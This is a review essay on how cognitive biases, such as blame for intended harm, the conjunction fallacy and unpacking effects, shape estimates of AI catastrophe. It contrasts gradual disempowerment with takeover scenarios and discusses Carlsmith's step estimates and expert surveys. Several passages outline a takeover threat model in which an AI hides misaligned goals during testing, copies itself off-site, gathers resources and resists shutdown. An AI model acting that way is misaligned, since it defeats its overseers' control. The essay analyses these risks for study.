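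AI is one of their examples. Researchers who see the danger as a superintelligence with the wrong goals will study when it might arrive and how to control it, and may overlook what weaker systems do to society. AI surveillance could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government identify people to repress. Automation and computer-generated propaganda could leave the public so distrustful that countries can no longer cooperate against other dangers.

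Liu and colleagues' formula predates the theory of gradual disempowerment but can accommodate it. The hazard would be cheap AI labour. The vulnerability would be that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and the exposure would be the number of institutions that adopt AI. A government could then reduce the risk without changing the technology, for instance by entrenching citizens' rights while it still depends on their taxes. Someone looking only for a dangerous AI system would be unlikely to think of such a measure.

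Citations give a rough idea of how much attention the broader approach has had. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, counted 1,046 citations for two papers in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk, and 24 for the paper on boring apocalypses. They call the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013, so they had much longer to collect citations. Each of his papers averaged about 39 citations a year, compared with 8 for the other, which reduces the gap from 44-fold to fivefold. Many authors also cite Bostrom just to define their terms.

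More attention to slow risks need not mean less for sudden ones. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, agree that most research concerns discrete "knock out" events, but they think a healthy field can study both. Sudden risks are not always taken seriously either. Liu and colleagues say the public tends to dismiss disaster scenarios, a tendency they associate with headlines about the *Terminator* films and list among the weaknesses that leave humanity less prepared.

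### Harm that somebody intended

People react more strongly to damage when they believe somebody caused it on purpose. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked 55 people to read about a man who had diverted a river and caused a water shortage, either by accident or deliberately. The participants then briefly saw an itemised list of the damage and estimated the total. The correct total was $2,862. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, those who read about an accident estimated $2,753 on average, while those who read about a deliberate act estimated $5,120. Ames suggested that governments might make the same error about terrorism and leave too little money for dangers such as global warming. Psychologists often attribute such results to a motive to blame, which they infer from other judgements. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify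 observed harms*, Ames and Fiske developed ways to measure that motive directly.

Legal training does not remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated the harm in a series of stories on a scale from 1 to 9. The accidental and deliberate harms covered the same range of severity, but all three groups rated the deliberate ones as worse. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated the deliberate harms about the same as the comparison group did but rated the accidents lower.

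Intent also affects how severely people want to punish someone. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants gave an average punishment rating of 54.5 to someone who had deliberately hurt another person and 21.4 to someone who had done so accidentally. They gave 37.1 for deliberate aggression against an object, more than for accidentally hurting a person.

Only the river experiment among these results clearly shows an error, because the true total was known. Punishing deliberate harm more harshly can be sensible, since it may deter others and a person who has attacked once may attack again. Similarly, a hostile AI that failed to seize power could learn from the attempt and look for another opening, whereas a market has no intent to hurt anyone. That is a reason to guard against hostile AI more carefully than against an equally damaging accident. Any further concern that came from anger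 alone would be a bias.

Structural risk has some culprits too. Experiments cited in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* suggest that people view man-made hazards more negatively than natural ones with the same outcome, and structural risk is man-made. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* notes, in a review of research on blame, that people also blame those who they think should have foreseen a harm but did not. If gradual disempowerment began to hurt voters, they could blame the companies and ministers who had ignored warnings about it.

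Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote two researchers, Kareiva and Carranza, who observed that films attribute environmental disasters to corporate greed or a flawed society, and that no big Hollywood film had attributed one to ignorance of how ecosystems work. A flawed society is a structural cause, so audiences will evidently watch a structural story if it gives them someone to be angry with. But they may then direct their anger at one greedy company, when the problem is that any company in its position would have done the same.

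### Describing AI as if it were a person

If people worry more about threats that seem intentional, describing AI systems as thinking and deciding might make them seem more dangerous. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes people's views. They recruited Americans online and analysed the answers of 815 who had passed a reading test. Most read articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version referred to how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to the mechanisms behind them.

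The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared how far people's views changed after each version. When they pooled the two technologies, Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included who should take responsibility for harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. For the articles about language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

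Another 97 people read articles that warned explicitly of catastrophe. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, and they described AI in more human-like terms in their own writing, but there was no clear evidence that they became more worried about losing control of AI. Participants' opinions could therefore change within a single session, but participants seem to have responded more to what the articles said about danger than to verbs like "think".

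The experiment counts against the idea that journalists' choice of verbs explains why takeover gets attention, but it did not compare a catastrophe that has a culprit with one that has none. The neutral articles described ordinary products, and saying that a system "decides" which film to recommend does not suggest hostile intent. Repeated exposure over years might also have effects that one session does not.

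### How AI safety researchers answer the argument

Kulveit's account of shell games and flinches is about people who know of gradual disempowerment and already accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. The general public may never have heard of gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit uses the term "shell game" for leaving the problem to whichever institution nobody is discussing. He took the term from an earlier post about proposals for controlling a superintelligence. He met this response most often among specialists in a single field. An economist, for example, has good tools for analysing wages but may assume that the state will go on taxing and redistributing as it does now. Kulveit grants that each reply is reasonable by itself, but argues that the institutions would all need people less at the same time and could fail together.

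Some people avoid the argument for structural risk more than they dispute it. A researcher agrees that AI could make human labour nearly worthless, then wants to discuss whether machines will ever be better at giving massages, and never gets to what a state would do with citizens it no longer needs. Other people treat the argument as a version of a familiar one, such as Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems.

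Alignment researchers often reply, third, that aligned AI will solve the problem later and that without it everyone is doomed anyway. Kulveit answers that they are imagining an AI that faithfully represents each individual. In practice, he argues, large companies and governments will build the most capable systems and decide whom they serve, and by then weaker AI will already have changed those organisations' incentives.

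Kulveit also points to incentives. People founded the leading AI laboratories out of concern about the technical risks of AI and about who would control it, and their plans depend on influence over the technology being enough. It's unclear whether this influence would help much against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that discusses future progress in biology in detail but becomes vague about how people will live once the economy no longer needs them. Outside the laboratories, grants and careers depend on established ways of thinking about AI risk. Kulveit guessed in 2025 that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

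Kulveit's co-authors have not endorsed these impressions, although some of them had noticed similar patterns. Kulveit did not count how many conversations went this way and how many did not.

### Ordinary reasons for looking away

Several readers of Kulveit's post thought he was overcomplicating matters. One wrote that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong, and don't trust the authors enough to study the details. This reader had stopped after the executive summary for what they called shallow reasons. They expected faster AI progress and more concentrated power than the scenario assumes, and they thought people do sometimes act against their immediate incentives. They held these views loosely and allowed that the theory might be right, but argued that it would seem to its author that readers were giving up on it for bad reasons either way.

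Kulveit replied that most people ignore most arguments, and that he was describing only how people respond once they engage. He added that the patterns might be specific to his own circles. Another commenter defended the shell game diagnosis on the grounds that it doesn't require speculating about anyone's motives, because if every specialist assumes that someone else's institution will solve the problem, the reasoning is faulty however the specialists feel about it.

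Another objection was that researchers produce so many grand theories of what AI will do to civilisation, most of them poor, that a busy reader has to dismiss nearly all of them quickly. The commenter who raised this predicted that making the argument 50% better would win over few people, while a recommendation from someone prestigious would win over many. They were not persuaded by the reply that the paper's introduction takes only ten minutes to read. They knew the authors and the related work, had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper, and still found it difficult. They also said they might see 100 interesting links in a day, which would take almost 17 hours to read at ten minutes each.

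Persuading critics may not get a theory much more attention either. One reader admitted to having strongly supported many theories and never mentioned them again for lack of time, and persuaded critics may also be too busy.

Others thought the argument gives people too little to work on. One commenter suspected that most of the neglect comes from a conscious judgement that these threats are vague while others are more obviously real and "shovel-ready". They wanted Kulveit and his colleagues to describe in detail how a particular state might change over five years, so that critics could dispute the steps. Another pointed out that the argument resembles earlier, failed predictions that machines would make workers redundant, so anyone who makes it today has to explain why this time is different before most people will listen.

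The paper did get some attention. A fairly senior employee of a large technology company sent its website to an acquaintance with a message to the effect that everyone was in serious trouble. The acquaintance, who reported the message, did not think the employee knew the acquaintance's views on AI risk, and guessed that others had received the same link.

### Telling bias from triage

Kulveit and his critics mostly agree that people heard the argument, changed the subject or stopped reading, and went back to their own work. A biased audience would behave like this, but so would a sensible audience with limited time, so the behaviour is weak evidence for either explanation. Telling them apart would require looking at cases where the two audiences would behave differently.

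Researchers could give people two unfamiliar arguments of equal length and difficulty, one about gradual disempowerment and one about a takeover, and record how many people finish each and how many change the subject afterwards. If people avoided both equally, the cause would be that they tend to avoid new theories. If they avoided only the argument without a culprit, Kulveit would have better evidence than he has now.

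Asking people to restate the argument before they reject it would also help. If they can explain why a state that no longer needs taxpayers would still redistribute wealth, they have considered the argument. Otherwise, they may have dismissed it because it made them uncomfortable, or may just have read it too quickly.

The shell game is easier to test because it concerns what specialists believe. One commenter suggested surveying people's answers. Suppose economists put the chance that the state would protect people at 80%, and political scientists put it at 20%. The economists would be relying on an institution that political scientists, who study it, do not trust. If each field trusted the others' institutions more than its own, the shell game would be real even if no individual was avoiding anything. If political scientists also said 80%, the economists' reply would look like ordinary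 deference to expertise.

A funder could test the complaint about vagueness by offering well-defined projects on gradual disempowerment, with the same pay and prestige as existing work on takeover. If researchers took them up, the earlier neglect was probably triage. If they still declined, bias would become more plausible, although some might lack the right training or think the risk too small to be worth their time.

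### What 59 leaders wanted in 2026

A February 2026 survey gives some idea of where people who work on existential risk want attention to go. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, the organisers asked attendees whether various dangers should receive more or fewer resources. Attendees answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), and 59 of them agreed to have their responses published.

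Respondents most clearly wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps establish a permanent authoritarian state. This risk averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected that AI could do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards less.

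Attendees who gave misaligned takeover a low score may still have worried about it. The question was about changes to current spending, so someone could consider it the greatest danger and still think it had enough money. One respondent said they had concentrated on the most neglected problems. The attendees also did not turn from a risk with a culprit to one without, because a human takeover has a culprit too, and a more familiar one. Another respondent supported more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

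The dangers for which the organisers reported the leaders' preferences do not include gradual disempowerment. The organisers did report wide agreement in attendees' memos for the meeting that risks from aligned AI deserve much more attention, but their examples were concentration of power, lock-in and authoritarian entrenchment. A separate probability question combined extinction with "permanent human disempowerment", whether fast or slow, much as the AI Impacts survey had. The survey therefore cannot show whether these leaders would have given gradual disempowerment more resources. Its absence could be a sign of low attention, or the organisers may have thought a broader category covered it.

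Kulveit had other objections to the survey. He wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had then given them a reading list with several memos by prominent figures who argued for more work on human takeover. He estimated that the invited group represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also found the question ambiguous, because attendees who assumed a fixed budget had to mark one danger down to mark another up, while those who assumed a growing budget could vote for everything.

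An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards one outlook and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had recommended only a few memos at the start. After that, they ranked memos by attendees' votes, and those about the risks of aligned AI proved popular. The organiser thought many people had probably answered before reading much, but did not have full data, so it is unclear how much the reading list affected the averages.

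## How added detail makes a scenario feel more probable

Takeover stories usually come with details, such as which company built the system, how it escaped and what it did next. Details help readers picture a scenario, but each one is another thing that has to come true. Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, two events together cannot be more probable than either one of them, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People who judge the combination more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, which makes their probability judgments incoherent.

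### The invasion of Poland

The best-known test on forecasters took place at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the answers of 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. A break in relations that comes with an invasion is still a break in relations, so the second figure should not have been higher.

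The ratio of the two averages understates the inconsistency. If half of all breaks in relations would involve an invasion of Poland, the second figure should be half of the first. If 0.14% is correct for any break, the second group should have estimated 0.07%, about a seventh of its actual estimate.

Other questions produced smaller gaps. The forecasters estimated a 0.22% chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

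In each pair, the added event is a plausible cause of the other. A break in relations would have been fairly likely if Soviet troops had entered Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman think people find this conditional probability easier to judge than the chance of the whole sequence. To test whether the causal link mattered, they asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% of the students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the same error.

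Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the conclusion was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The version with the motive is less probable, because Mr P. could have killed an employee for other reasons.

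A takeover story includes this kind of motive. The system seizes power because its developers might switch it off or because it needs resources. In a story of gradual disempowerment, nobody intends the final outcome, although a manager who automates a department has a motive for that one step. Added detail might therefore inflate estimates of takeover more than estimates of structural risk. But people also made the error on the questions about floods and oil prices, which involved no villain. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises estimates when it is not obvious in advance, so the effect should be weaker among readers who already know why an AI might seek power.

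### Whether the forecasters had overlooked something

The Istanbul averages contradict each other, but we can't tell from them which one was wrong. Mentioning Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first group had not considered. If so, the second group was better informed, and the mistake was the first group's low estimate for a break in relations. No forecaster gave incoherent estimates, because each saw only one version.

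The oil question gives this reading some support. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the gap was smaller there because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption will think of higher prices unprompted. The forecasters certainly knew about Poland, where the government had declared martial law seven months earlier, but people can know about a danger and not think of it while answering a question.

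A misreading of the shorter statement does not explain the result. Someone who sees both statements might take the shorter one to mean a break in relations *without* an invasion, but the first group never saw the version with the invasion, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*.

People make the same error even with both descriptions in front of them, so overlooked routes cannot fully explain it either. Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

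A variation on the Linda problem separates the effect of a reminder from the effect of an added claim. Three groups rated different statements about her on a nine-point scale of likelihood:

| Statement | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Linda is a bank teller | 3.3 |
| Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement | 3.9 |
| Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement | 4.5 |

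The first two statements are logically equivalent, so mentioning feminism produced half of the rise. The other half came from asserting that she is a feminist, and being reminded of feminism cannot justify that half. The split might be different for Poland, because an invasion could cause a break in relations, whereas feminism does not cause anyone to become a bank teller. A third group in Istanbul could have settled this by estimating the chance of a break in relations "for any reason, including an invasion of Poland". An answer of 0.47% or more would have meant that the first group had not thought of Poland.

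A reader may reasonably raise her estimate of the probability of an AI takeover if a story shows her a possibility she had never considered, such as an AI hiring people over the internet to do physical work. If she already knew that every step was possible, the story gives her no such reason.

### When people follow the rule

Even when people compare the two statements side by side, most still rate the combination as more likely, as 85% did for Linda. Asking students which statement they would bet $10 on reduced the error to 56%. Training in statistics helped more, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error. Expertise in the subject did not prevent it. When Tversky and Kahneman gave physicians case descriptions, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

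Asking for counts instead of percentages was the most effective change. Students estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had one. The table gives the share of students whose second estimate was higher than their first.

| Form of the question | Share making the error |
| --- | --- |
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
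| Counts out of 100 men | 25% |
| Counts, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think that people who imagine 100 individual men can see that the older heart patients are a subset of the heart patients. Asking "how many" instead of "how probable" may also make people less likely to answer a different question, such as which description makes more sense.

A survey about AI could copy this by asking people to imagine 1,000 possible futures and estimate how many include AI systems seizing power, and how many include them doing so by releasing an engineered virus. Possible futures are harder to picture than patients, so the improvement might be smaller. In ordinary life, nobody sets up the comparison for people. They read a takeover story one week and hear a general claim about AI the next, so they are closer to the forecasters in Istanbul, who saw only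 one version.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky suggests that those forecasters should have been suspicious of the word "and" and cut their estimate for the combined event by a factor of at least four. He adds that they might also have listed other reasons for a break in relations. The discount lowers an inflated estimate of the detailed event, while the list raises an estimate of the general event that is too low. A fixed discount is crude, though, because the gap for the oil question was less than twofold.

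### Detailed takeover stories as forecasts

Yudkowsky aimed his criticism at futurists. When someone describes a future nanotechnology war in which China breaks an arms control agreement, he asks how they know it will be China. Since then, people worried about AI takeover have written stories with at least as much detail. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company as AI gradually takes over its research. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky himself published with Soares later that year, includes a story about a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes its developers and eventually causes human extinction.

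A short version of such a story might have five steps:

1. A company trains a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended.
2. The system hides this during testing.
3. It copies itself to computers that the company does not control.
4. It acquires money and human helpers.
5. It defeats every attempt to stop it.

If each of a story's five steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The story reads smoothly because every step is more likely than not, even though the story as a whole is unlikely. Published stories contain many more than five steps.

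A low probability for one story does not mean a low probability for takeover. If AI could seize power in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance that one of them happens is 20%. A critic who calls takeover unlikely because *AI 2027* has at most a 2% chance of coming true is overlooking the other ways takeover could happen.

The storytellers make essentially this defence themselves. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered a concrete scenario for others to criticise, wrote a second ending, and explained that their median forecasts were somewhat later than the dates in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as an illustration of how extinction could happen. They believe the outcome is predictable even though the path is not. Yudkowsky often compares this to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its moves.

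The defence is logically sound, but the class may still be improbable. All ten variants might depend on the same premise, such as developers failing to give AI the goals they intended. Someone who puts the chance of that at 15% cannot give each variant 2%, because the total of 20% would be higher than the chance of the premise. The chess comparison works only if the AI is far stronger than everyone trying to stop it, which many critics of takeover scenarios dispute.

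Even if readers accept an author's disclaimer that a story is only an illustration, they may still come away with a higher estimate of takeover risk because the plot made sense. An experimenter could measure this by giving one group the story and another a plain list of the abilities the AI uses in it, then asking both how likely a takeover is by any route. Both groups would have the same information, so a higher estimate among the story's readers would be due to the storytelling.

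Writers on structural risk also use detailed stories, and readers need to correct for the effect of detail in these too. The exact sequence of events in Kasirzadeh's account of 2040 is very unlikely, however likely an accumulative catastrophe is in general.

### Splitting an argument into steps

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake and underestimate how probable a scenario with many steps is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or a little under 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Trump won the nomination.

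Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue against the whole method. The multiplication itself is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The later terms are hard to estimate. Having won the first four stages, Trump was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had thought in August, but Yudkowsky believes that people adjust too little when they only imagine such a surprise. People also forget alternative routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, which was Silver's sixth stage. Because most people are reluctant to give any step a chance of 90% or more, a sceptic can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

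Several readers disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets critics dismiss an argument without showing that any of its numbers are wrong. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters used this method all the time. Trump's victory also does not prove that 2% was unreasonable in August 2015, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital accepts this and instead criticizes the 50% assigned to each of the last two stages, assuming Trump had already passed the first four.

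People may overestimate the probability of an AI takeover when the argument for it is told as a story, and underestimate it when the argument is broken into a list of steps.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known list of this kind for AI comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who in April 2021 estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the steps above it had happened.

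| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
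| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warned that the result might depend on the number of steps, so he added a three-step version, which also gave about 5%. But he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version when he wrote the shorter one, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter.

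In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% estimate came largely from splitting the scenario into steps. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two. When Soares tried both formats himself, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and took the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

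Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares, however, was about AI. In the three-step version, Carlsmith gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%. Both used the same number of steps, so the step count cannot directly explain the difference, although Carlsmith may have been too reluctant to give high probabilities.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, it is very unlikely that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He considers three steps close to the minimum for AI, because the technology has to arrive, it has to be hard to control, and people have to fail to control it. When a single cause links several steps, he would make that cause its own step. In Trump's case, a forecaster could have first asked whether he was an unusually effective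 campaigner.

Soares thinks survival should be the outcome that has a long list of requirements. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raises a similar concern. Carlsmith had asked whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's choice of question may have biased estimates downwards.

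It is unclear how much these criticisms contributed to Carlsmith's revision, because he gave no reasons in the note announcing his new estimate. In his replies to Soares, he was considering a higher figure for the fifth step, because a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to lose control completely. Raising only that step from 40% to 80% would bring the total to about 10%. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the first step has become much more likely than it seemed in 2021. Setting it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of 8%.

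### The conjunctions in gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment also requires several things to go wrong, though accounts of it seldom list them one by one. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture. If any one of these continued to serve people, it might be able to correct the others.

If the economy, the state and culture each have a 30% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the failures are linked. On that view, the economy might have a 30% chance of failing, the state a 70% chance if the economy has failed, and culture an 80% chance if both have. The chance that all three fail is then 17%, about six times as high.

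Someone who holds the second view could still give each institution a 30% chance of failure when asked about it separately. For example, the state might fail in 70% of the futures in which the economy fails but in only 13% of the others, which comes to 30% overall. Asking economists about the economy and political scientists about the state would therefore miss the disagreement. A survey would need to ask how likely the state is to protect people in a world where the economy no longer needs them. Specialists avoid this same question in Kulveit's shell game.

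The links between institutions are a real reason to expect them to fail together, but they can also lead people to overestimate how likely that is. Tversky and Kahneman found that people overestimate combinations of events when one seems to cause another, and an account in which each failure leads to the next connects every event this way. Even a reader who is unsure about every link can check her estimates, because the chance that all three institutions fail cannot be higher than the chance that the economy fails. If she starts with 30% for the economy and finishes the argument with 40% for gradual disempowerment, she has either made a conjunction error or changed her mind about the economy.

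The result also depends on how many failures are necessary. If people would lose their influence permanently once any two of the three had failed, independent chances of 30% each would give a probability of 22% instead of 2.7%. This changes the result more than linking the failures does, so anyone who estimates the probability of gradual disempowerment should first say what has to fail.

### Extinction questions in the 2023 survey

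Part of the 2023 survey of AI researchers closely resembles the Istanbul experiment. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of the three questions about extinction or comparable disempowerment.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
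| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A catastrophe that happens because people cannot control advanced AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances. The second question should therefore have received estimates no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. This looks like a conjunction error by experts in the field.

The shares in the last column make the error look much less certain. The gap between the first two questions is four percentage points. If the wording made no difference, about 48.3% of both groups would give at least 10%, and the standard error of the gap would be

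√(0.483 × 0.517 × (1/1,321 + 1/661)) ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

The observed gap is weak evidence of a conjunction error. It is 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Because the published percentages are rounded, the exact gap could be anywhere from three to five points, which would put that probability between about 21% and 4%.

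The medians exaggerate the gap because researchers favour round numbers. Many answered 5% or 10%, and few chose anything in between. If the share of a group answering at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%, the median can double from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* shows how tightly the answers cluster. AI Impacts looked below the median to check whether less worried researchers might have dropped out, and found that the 45th and 47.5th percentiles were also 5%.

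An effect as large as the one in Istanbul would have been hard to miss. If mentioning loss of control had tripled every estimate, everyone who would otherwise have answered 5% would have answered 15%, and far more than 51% would have reached 10%. AI researchers may not have needed a reminder that people could lose control of AI, just as the forecasters needed little help to connect oil consumption with oil prices.

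Adding a time limit to the question made a clearer difference. The share of researchers giving at least 10% was six points lower than without the limit, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. The researchers therefore gave lower estimates when a date narrowed the question, as the conjunction rule requires. They did not give lower estimates when a cause narrowed it, but that would still be coherent if they thought nearly every AI catastrophe would involve a loss of control. Many could have thought so, because "human inability to control" AI can describe both a sudden takeover and an economy that people can no longer steer.

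## How dividing up the possibilities changes the estimates

A questionnaire about AI catastrophe could offer three options: takeover, misuse and structural risk. It could also list three kinds of takeover, or four kinds of structural risk, and still cover the same futures. Someone with consistent beliefs would give structural risk the same total probability on every version. In experiments on other topics, people's totals change with the list, so whoever writes the list can change the result without meaning to.

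### Support theory

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event usually seems more likely when its general description is unpacked into a list of the cases it covers. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more likely than "death from an accident", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

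The theory gives each description A a support value s(A), which represents how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide to show how support depends on wording:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger).

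Mentioning both kinds of killer can raise support for the homicide hypothesis, and judging each kind separately and adding the results can raise it further. Koehler and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a list reminds people of cases they had overlooked or draws their attention to cases they already knew about.

Suppose a woman assumes that AI will cause a catastrophe, either a takeover or a structural one, and estimates how likely each is. If takeover has a support of 6 in her mind and "structural risk" has 3, she gives structural risk 3/9, or 33%. A lecturer then replaces "structural risk" with a list: an economy that no longer needs workers, a government that no longer needs taxpayers, and a war that AI made more likely. If the list has a support of 6, her estimate rises to 6/12, or 50%. If the lecturer then unpacked takeover too, and its support doubled to 12, her estimate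 would return to 33%.

In *Testing the Nonextensionality of Support Theory*, Kramer (2003) found that estimates rose slightly when an experimenter spelled out all the hypotheses at once, but the increase was not statistically significant. Unpacking therefore seems to distort a comparison mainly when one side is unpacked more than the other.

### How doctors judged their patients

Expertise does not remove the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University a short description of a young actress with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that she had exactly one condition and that their estimates should add up to 100%.

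Both groups of doctors read the same facts about the patient. "None of the above" on the short list covered the three diagnoses added to the longer list and any other condition. Doctors with the short list gave it an average probability of 50%, while those with the longer list gave the same set of possibilities 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

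A second experiment makes it unlikely that forgetting about appendicitis explains the estimates of the doctors with the short list. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the chance of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
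| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The physicians already knew that a patient might live for five years, so naming an outcome probably didn't remind them of it but made them concentrate on it and give too little weight to the rest. All four average estimates were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case we know the estimates were too high. If four panels of experts separately estimated the chances of takeover, misuse, an AI-driven war and gradual disempowerment, all four estimates might be too high for the same reason.

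The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students gave the same man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another group gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. But a total near 100% shows only that the two groups agreed. Either estimate might still have risen if Redelmeier and colleagues had listed the ways that outcome could happen.

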